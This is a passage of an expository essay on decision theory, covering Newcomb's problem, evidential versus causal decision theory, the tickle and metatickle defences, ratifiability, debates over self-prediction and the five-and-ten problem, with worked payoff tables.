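Hoang concludes that a decision can select the option with the highest conditional expectation, but that no decision procedure can guarantee this in every problem. He notes that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, because AIXI's environment can respond to its decisions but not to its uncertainty about them. This exemption doesn't extend to an agent living among others who can study it.

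The theorem is only that some such problem exists, and the one in the proof depends on an abrupt change in where Omega puts the prize. Suppose Omega instead put the prize in the first of two boxes with probability 1 − *p*₁, where *p*₁ is Emma's probability that Dan goes to that box. If *p*₁ were one half, the boxes would be equally good, so neither choice would be a mistake. Omega can guarantee that Emma expects a bad decision only by moving the whole prize in response to a tiny change in her beliefs.

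### An estimate that is always wrong

The forum puzzle *The Unexpected Clanging* replaces the decision with a probability estimate. A toy monkey with a cymbal is in one of two boxes and will clang in exactly an hour. You have until three seconds before the clang to settle on a probability, *p*, that it is in the first box. Omega has simulated your whole deliberation in advance and put the monkey in the first box with probability *p*/2, or with certainty if *p* is 0 or you form no estimate.

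| Your last estimate | The actual probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1 |

No estimate is right, because the only number equal to half of itself is 0, and Omega has made an exception for 0. You can know your estimate is wrong as soon as you settle on it, but by then you have no time to change it, and Omega would have foreseen the change anyway.

The puzzle is meant to show that a predictor can exploit someone's expectations even if she never acts on them. In Theorem 1, by contrast, all of Emma's beliefs may be true. She is right about where the prize is and how likely Dan is to miss it, and only Dan's decision suffers.

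One commenter asks why it would matter to be slightly off. If the reward depended on how close the estimate was, you could answer 0.001, be wrong by 0.0005, and lose almost nothing. Another commenter points out that every computable function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. If Omega's rule had no jumps, some estimate would have to be correct, because a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the line on which the estimate equals the actual probability. The puzzle avoids this by jumping from nearly 0 to 1 when the estimate reaches 0. (The same commenter adds that Omega could compute a rule with jumps if the agent could give only fractions as answers.)

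In these two problems, the predictor needs access to the agent's beliefs and control over the payoffs, but it doesn't need to understand the agent better than the agent understands itself.

### How an outsider could know more

In another exchange in the comments on *The Unexpected Clanging*, one participant asks who could know his future decisions better than he does, and so well that even randomizing wouldn't help. The reply is that other people already have a slight sense of what we will do, and that a theory that ignores this will be slightly wrong.

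Theorem 2 supports the reply to some extent, since with Newcomb's usual payoffs an advantage of one part in a thousand is enough to change what EDT recommends. But the predictor must improve on what the agent already knows, not just on a coin toss. A waiter who correctly predicts that a regular customer will order coffee doesn't have this advantage, because she already knew what she would order.

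Hoang admits that it seems odd for an observer to predict Alice's choice better than she can just before she makes it. He cites Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity that precedes a conscious decision, though these would give a predictor a lead of only a fraction of a second. He adds that large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how they make decisions, and that a philosopher who has taught Newcomb's problem for decades might predict her students' reactions very well. These examples make it plausible that outsiders have information the agent lacks. The theorem also assumes that the predictor has *all* of the agent's information, which the examples don't show, since the philosopher doesn't know, for instance, what her student read last night.

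An outsider could also have a faster computer. Hoang mentions that an agent might know its own decision algorithm and every input to it but still be unable to tell what it will decide without running the algorithm. Omega could have the same data and already have run the algorithm. The theorem can't represent this advantage, because an ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from her data. A real agent would learn something from Omega's forecast, so its choice could be evidence about the box even though Omega had no extra data. The first corollary's advice to take both boxes might then be wrong by EDT's own standard.

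### Different priors and private facts

The proof begins with Emma's willingness to adopt Omega's forecast, which requires them to share a prior. Suppose Omega has far more data than Emma but forecasts 30 percent whatever it learns. Its extra data then has no effect on the forecast, so Dan's choice is no evidence about what is in the box, and Emma favours taking both boxes.

Hoang suggests that if Emma is unsure of Omega's prior, she should assign probabilities to the priors it might have. He conjectures that she would still favour taking only one box if she gave some probability to Omega's actual prior and thought Omega was sufficiently close to omniscient.

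A weaker condition covers many of these cases. Let *f* be Omega's forecast, however it was made, and suppose the coin still lands heads with probability *f*. The chance of a full box given a choice is then the average forecast Emma would expect given that choice. Taking one box is at least as good when:

E(*f* given one box) − E(*f* given both) ≥ *r*/R

This doesn't require a shared prior, a complete copy of Emma's data, or even accurate probability estimates from Omega. If Omega's forecast averages 2 percent for people who take one box and 1 percent for people who take both, it badly underestimates the first group, but EDT still favours one box by $20,000 to $11,000. Hoang remarks that his result needs only a forecast that stays strongly correlated with Dan's choice after accounting for Emma's data, but with these payoffs a weak correlation is enough.

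If Emma has all of Omega's data and more, she can work out Omega's forecast herself. She then only needs to learn how the coin landed, and if she thinks the toss was independent of Dan's choice, she favours taking both boxes. The one exception Hoang notes is that a third party with more data than Emma might have tampered with the coin.

In the most realistic case, Emma and Omega each have data that the other lacks. Hoang leaves this case open, but he expects that the more data Emma has compared with Omega, the better taking both boxes will look to her.

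Neal's work on predictors who sort people into categories suggests judging an agent's data by its relevance to the forecast rather than by its amount. If all the groups are the same size and the agent has no idea how their members choose, it should put the chance that the predictor is right at 70 percent, the predictor's overall accuracy, whichever choice it makes. This holds even if the agent knows its category and has noticed a headache that the predictor doesn't know about, because the headache isn't evidence about the forecast.

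Private facts matter when the agent has some idea what they imply. If the agent knows that people with headaches nearly always take both boxes, and that the predictor can't detect headaches, its choice may be weak evidence about the forecast. The tickle defence relies on such facts, which an agent might discover by introspection. An agent's advantage over a predictor therefore depends on whether its knowledge helps it foresee its own choice or the forecast, and even a large number of private memories may not help with either.

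### What a follower of CDT can accept

Emma's comparison uses the chance of a full box *given* each choice, while CDT uses the agent's unconditional probabilities for facts that its choice can't affect. Neal reports that the philosopher David Lewis considered this essential. The unconditional probability of a full box is *p*, by the third step of the proof, so CDT favours both boxes by *r* whatever σ² is. If Omega's forecast is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, EDT favours one box by $820,000 to $181,000, while CDT favours both by $501,000 to $500,000. Carl, who follows CDT, could accept every step of the proof and still take both boxes.

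Hoang deliberately leaves out causation because he regards a causal model as an addition to the laws of probability. He writes that people who take one box and people who take both can't both be right about the expected rewards. But the first group may be calculating the expected reward as EDT defines it, and the second as CDT defines it. This difference is easy to miss because Hoang calls EDT's quantity "counterfactual", a word many causal theorists would use for CDT's.

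Hoang's model improves on Wolpert and Benford's account, in which a choice independent of the forecast belongs to a separate game. In Hoang's model, independence is the case where σ² is zero, and a predictor can move away from it gradually as it learns more.

The theorem doesn't cover the case where Emma is certain what Dan will do. If *p* were 1, taking both boxes would have probability zero, and calculating the chance of a full box given that choice would require dividing by zero.

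## If the agent knows itself completely

Hoang's result implies that EDT takes both boxes if the predictor knows no more than the agent about what the agent will do. The philosopher Ellery Eells had reached a similar conclusion in the early 1980s. He argued that a rational agent who knows its own beliefs and desires has no reason to treat its choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, however well the predictor has read its mind.

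### The tickle defence

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a tickle in the little finger. Suppose you feel the tickle exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether your finger tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. The tickle *screens off* the choice from the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

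An inclination can do the same work. Suppose that half of all people lean toward one box when they arrive and half lean toward both, and that 95 percent of each group end up choosing as they leaned. The predictor reads people's leanings correctly 95 percent of the time, and fills the box for those who seem to lean toward one. Its misreadings have nothing to do with who changes their mind. Before Edith, our follower of EDT, notices her own leaning, her chance of a full box if she takes one is:

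0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

| What Edith has noticed | Chance of a full box: one / both | Expected payoff: one | Expected payoff: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90.5% / 9.5% | $905,000 | $96,000 |
| She leans toward one box | 95% / 95% | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| She leans toward both | 5% / 5% | $50,000 | $51,000 |

Edith would take one box if she never looked inward, and both boxes after noticing either leaning.

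A better predictor wouldn't rely on her first leaning. If it foresaw that she would notice the leaning and switch, it would forecast "both" and leave the box empty. Eells therefore needed something closer to the final choice, and used what he called a *metatickle*, a statement of the agent's beliefs and desires. His argument runs as follows:

1. Something about the agent causes both its choice and the forecast.
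2. In a rational agent, this common cause affects the choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one act look best.
3. The agent believes this, and knows its beliefs and desires.
4. The agent therefore already has whatever information its choice could give it about the common cause, and so about the box.

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, gave a version of this argument that doesn't need the common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. When the agent starts deliberating, its choice may be evidence about the box. By the end, it knows which beliefs and desires it will act on, so the act gives it no further evidence about the box.

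### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey also proposed that an agent should make only *ratifiable* choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected payoff assuming the agent has finally decided on it. To test this, we have to separate the decision from the act. Suppose the predictor foresees decisions with 90 percent accuracy but cannot foresee whether people will carry them out.

| Edith has decided on | Chance of a full box | Payoff if she then takes one | Payoff if she then takes both |
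|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Edith's decision to take one box isn't ratifiable, because once she has made it, she would do better to take both. The decision to take both is ratifiable, so the test gives CDT's answer here using only EDT's conditional probabilities.

### Deliberation that gets stuck

Neither Eells's basic argument nor Jeffrey's describes how an agent gets from its first thoughts to its final ones. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this process and found that the agent might never decide to take both boxes.

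In Skyrms's model, the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected payoff. Let *q* be Edith's probability that she will take both boxes. Let the *gap* be the chance that the opaque box is full given that she takes one box, minus the chance that it is full given that she takes both. Skyrms took from Eells and Jeffrey the idea that the gap closes as the agent becomes sure what it will do. With the usual payoffs, EDT favours taking one box while the gap is above 0.001. The figures below use the simple rule gap = 3.2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), which fits these assumptions.

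| *q* | Gap | Better act, and by how much | Effect on Edith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box, $799,000 | *q* falls |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | One box, about $30,700 | *q* falls |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Neither | *q* stays put |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Both, about $680 | *q* rises |

Edith ends up almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would become certain of taking both only if she had started out more than 99.97 percent sure of it. When she gets stuck short of certainty, the two acts have the same expected payoff, so EDT arguably allows either. CDT allows only taking both boxes, so the two theories still differ.

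Eells replied that an agent who feels some urgency to act won't stay undecided. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences about the outcomes, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory. Huttegger instead blames Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as the agent becomes sure of an act. Edith has no reason to stop thinking just because two payoffs are equal, since her choice still carries evidence that she hasn't taken into account. If she keeps learning about her own attitudes, the gap falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes becomes the better option. In Huttegger's model, she may lean toward taking one box at first, but she always ends up certain to take both.

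This repairs the tickle defence only if the gap keeps closing. Huttegger accepts that sometimes it won't. Deliberation might cycle, or the agent might believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

### Causes the agent cannot see

David Lewis, who defended CDT, granted that a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory "should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". Something besides beliefs and desires may influence a partly rational agent, or the agent may be unable to tell how strong its desires are until it acts. Vera is such an agent, since her hidden dislike of looking greedy affected her choice, and we can still ask what she ought to do.

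Huttegger answers that every decision theory demands a lot of the agents who use it. CDT requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which the agent may also be unable to do. He argues that we should compare two theories as guides by comparing their best versions, used by agents who can follow them. He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that knowing one's beliefs doesn't require being able to put them into words. If beliefs can be unconscious, beliefs about one's own beliefs can be unconscious too.

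Huttegger's reply is fair as a way of comparing ideals, but it doesn't help Vera. An omniscient predictor would know about her dislike even if she didn't.

The forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents whose design makes the defence fail. One module holds the agent's beliefs, which don't include what its utility function is. A second module combines those beliefs with the utility function to pick an act, and the first has no access to this process. Such an agent uses its utility function in every decision without knowing what it is, so its own act may be the first evidence it gets about what it wants. If a predictor filled the boxes by reading the utility function, the act would also be evidence about whether the million is there.

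Huttegger says that an agent acts *with integrity* if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts as correct. An agent that suspects hidden factors also affect its choice doesn't see itself as acting with integrity. Huttegger doesn't consider this suspicion irrational, but thinks it makes the agent partly an observer of its own behaviour. An agent with this suspicion may take one box if it follows EDT, but would still take both if it follows CDT.

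Neal in effect excludes the tickle defence by definition. He requires that nothing the agent knows, even a first inclination toward one box, should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Edith no longer meets this condition once she notices her leaning. When she leans toward one box, she thinks the predictor is 95 percent likely to be right if she takes one box and 5 percent likely if she takes both.

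He also requires that each choice be one that some participants will end up making. If fully rational people would all choose alike, assuming that everyone is fully rational would break this condition. That assumption makes the tickle defence work, but it would then also remove the differences between people that a predictor needs skill to detect.

### Evidence in the final step

Even an agent who knows all its beliefs and desires may not carry out its decision. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. In van Fraassen's version, each prisoner might decide to inform and then fail to do it, or decide not to inform and then do it. One prisoner's tendency to slip is highly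 correlated with the other's, though neither causes the other. Since slips don't come from beliefs, desires or deliberation, knowing all about those can't screen off the correlation.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Edith has decided to take both boxes, but there is a small chance that she will slip and take only one. Suppose also that the predictor foresees what she will actually take, including any slip, with 90 percent accuracy whether she takes one box or both. Even after she has decided, the opaque box is then 90 percent likely to be full if she takes one and 10 percent likely if she takes both. The expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one and $101,000 for taking both, so her decision to take both is no longer ratifiable, and a decision to take one would be.

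It is hard to see how an ordinary predictor could foresee such slips, but an omniscient one would by definition. We therefore can't rely on Jeffrey's test to make EDT take both boxes against an omniscient predictor.

Ahmed defends EDT and thinks an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem when the choice really is evidence about the million. He can still use the tickle defence in medical cases, such as one in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, because a smoker can notice the urge. Huttegger counts him among the critics of the metatickle argument.

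Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses one of Ahmed's cases against CDT, in which the final act is perfect evidence about the past. An agent who is certain that determinism is true must decide whether to raise its arm. Let P be the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that the arm stays down.

| | P is true | P is false |
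|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The usual versions of CDT recommend raising the arm, because nothing the agent does now can change what happened yesterday or the laws of nature, and raising it pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1, and if it keeps the arm down, P is true and it gains $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is right. The agent's knowledge of its beliefs and desires can't screen off P from the act unless that knowledge already settles which act the agent will perform.

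Kment thinks Newcomb cases support CDT, so he doesn't conclude that EDT is right in general. He proposes that agents follow EDT on the assumption that facts they can't affect determine their action, follow CDT on the opposite assumption, and weight the two results by how likely they think each assumption is.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

An agent that knew everything about itself would know what it was going to choose. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that an agent can usefully predict its own choice while it is still deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of their claim. The weak version is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong version is that it gives them no probabilities at all.

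The strong version seems to threaten EDT, which uses the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes one box. The usual definition of that conditional probability divides by the probability of taking one box. Rabinowicz replies that an agent could have the conditional probability without the unconditional one, but he also shows that conditional probabilities running in both directions can determine the missing unconditional probability. Suppose Edith thinks the box is full for 90 percent of people who take one box and 10 percent of those who take both. She also thinks that 90 percent of people with a full box take only that box, compared with 10 percent of those with an empty one. If she applies all four figures to herself, her probability of taking one box must be 50 percent.

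One argument for the strong version comes from betting. Suppose an agent prefers taking both boxes to taking one by 4 units of utility, and Spohn offers her bets that she will take one:

- A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5. This is more than enough to make one box her best option, so she should accept the bet and take one box.
- A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but a net gain of only 2. This isn't enough, so she should refuse.

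Spohn concludes that the agent has no probability for taking one box. Such a probability should determine the odds at which she would bet on it, but the odds make no difference here.

Rabinowicz objects that she should accept the first bet only if she is confident that she would then take one box, which is itself a prediction about her own choice. He accepts that offering someone a bet on her own action can change what she is likely to do, but he thinks this shows that bets are sometimes a poor way to measure a probability, not that there is no probability to measure.

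Rabinowicz also designs a bet that wouldn't change the agent's motives. She agrees to a price of 30 for a bet that pays 100 if she takes one box, but the other party decides whether she buys or sells it. If her probability of taking one box is 0.3, both sides of the bet are worth nothing to her. If it is 0.4, buying is worth 10 and selling costs her 10. If she has no idea which side she will get and guards against the worst case, she accepts only if the price matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what the other party will do.

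Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) treats the act and the bet on it as a single choice. An agent who prefers both boxes can take them and bet that she will, so she should be willing to pay any price for the bet up to the full prize. If we equate her probability with her betting rate, she is then certain that she will choose rationally. But on the weak version of the claim, an option she is certain not to choose isn't open to her, so only rational options would be left and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks this would make the principles empty, though he doesn't call it incoherent, and that agents should avoid it by not assigning probabilities to their own choices.

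Rabinowicz argues that two acts can be worth doing together even if one of them isn't worth doing alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Likewise, an agent who isn't sure she will take both boxes shouldn't pay the full value of the prize for a bet that she will. Levi replies that such doubts have no place in his example, because the agent controls the act and the bet together. This is a reasonable defence of the example, but Levi acknowledges that his argument still requires probabilities to match betting rates, and Rabinowicz has given a good reason to doubt that they always do.

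### What a self-prediction is for

Spohn argues more simply that the agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in the decision, because the agent picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that an agent might have had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, and that starting to deliberate is no reason to discard that evidence. The agent might also use the probabilities to save time, by giving less attention to options it is unlikely to take. And they help explain why people waver when their leaning toward an act is evidence that the act will turn out badly.

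Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, has an example in which each side is partly right. A predictor has put $100 in each of two boxes if it forecast that you would take the left one, and $10 in each if it forecast the right one. You are certain that the forecast is accurate. If you are 70 percent sure that you will take the left box, a follower of CDT expects the same from either:

0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $10 = $73

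Predicting your own choice changes how much you expect to get, but under CDT it gives you no reason to prefer either box. EDT favours the left box by $90. Gallow thinks this confuses control over what you believe with control over what is in the boxes. As you lean toward the left box, you gain evidence that both boxes hold $100, but you don't change what is in them.

Joyce also rejects Levi and Spohn's claim. He holds that a deliberating agent can have beliefs about what it will do, and that these beliefs can support themselves, since deciding on an act gives the agent good reason to expect to do it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that much of the disagreement is about the meaning of words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, by contrast, argues that Levi and Spohn are wrong and that the main arguments for their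 claim fail.

A case from *Prediction and Decision* (2026) suggests that at least one real distinction between predicting and deciding remains. In it, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

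None of this stops someone else from predicting the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) formulates a claim that might rule out such predictions in some cases. According to this claim, if an agent is free to choose and doesn't randomize, even full information about the agent and its situation won't always make its choice predictable. Newcomb's problem could still arise if the claim is true, because it needs a predictor for only one agent.

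### The five-and-ten problem

The tickle defence requires the agent to know its beliefs and desires and still be able to compare its options. Doing both is hard for a *logically omniscient* agent, which knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows its own code and inputs, and the code doesn't randomize, it knows what it will do.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants only money, so it should take the $10. Suppose it is certain that it will. To calculate its expected payoff from taking the $5, it has to divide the probability that it takes the $5 and gets a given payoff by the probability that it takes the $5. Both probabilities are 0, so the result is undefined.

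An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong in a worse way. One such agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. The agent receives whichever bill it takes.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It looks false, but a long enough search will find a proof of it:

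1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent can find. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is also true.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
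5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of S, and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true of this agent. The mistake is to use S as a guide to what *would* happen if the agent took the $10. S is true only because the agent makes the bad choice not to take it, so thinking for longer doesn't help.

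*Embedded Agency* points out that this agent has a built-in bias, because it takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. An agent could instead look for any proof about what its actions lead to and take the better action, but its choice would then depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

Giving the agent a tiny chance of acting by mistake would avoid dividing by zero, but the agent would then be working out what happens when it makes a mistake. If it took the $10 only when its circuits were failing, it might expect to have to pay for repairs after taking the $10, and take the $5 for that reason.

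Edith has the same problem if she becomes completely certain that she will take both boxes, because EDT then has no defined payoff for taking one. Huttegger avoids this by using the values that the probabilities approach as she nears certainty. CDT uses unconditional probabilities, so it doesn't have to divide by the probability of an action, but it still needs a sensible account of what would happen if the agent did something it can prove it won't do.

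### Whether the predictor's evidence is within reach

For agents who haven't yet worked out their choice, the dispute depends on whether they can discover the evidence the predictor used. If the predictor relied only on beliefs and desires that the agent also knows, and these affect the choice in the way Eells supposed, EDT recommends taking both boxes. If it relied on a desire the agent hasn't noticed, a future slip of the hand or the act itself, the agent's choice may still be evidence about what is in the opaque box.

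With the usual payoffs, very little hidden evidence is enough. Suppose Edith has examined herself thoroughly and found that she leans toward one box, but the predictor has also picked up a faint trace of something she can't detect. The chance of a full box is now 95.1 percent if she takes one and 94.9 percent if she takes both:

- opaque box only: 0.951 × $1,000,000 = $951,000
- both boxes: 0.949 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $950,000

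EDT again recommends taking one box, because of a difference of a fifth of a percentage point. It would recommend that Edith take both only if she knew almost everything relevant that the predictor knows. Few people could be sure they knew that much if the predictor were omniscient.
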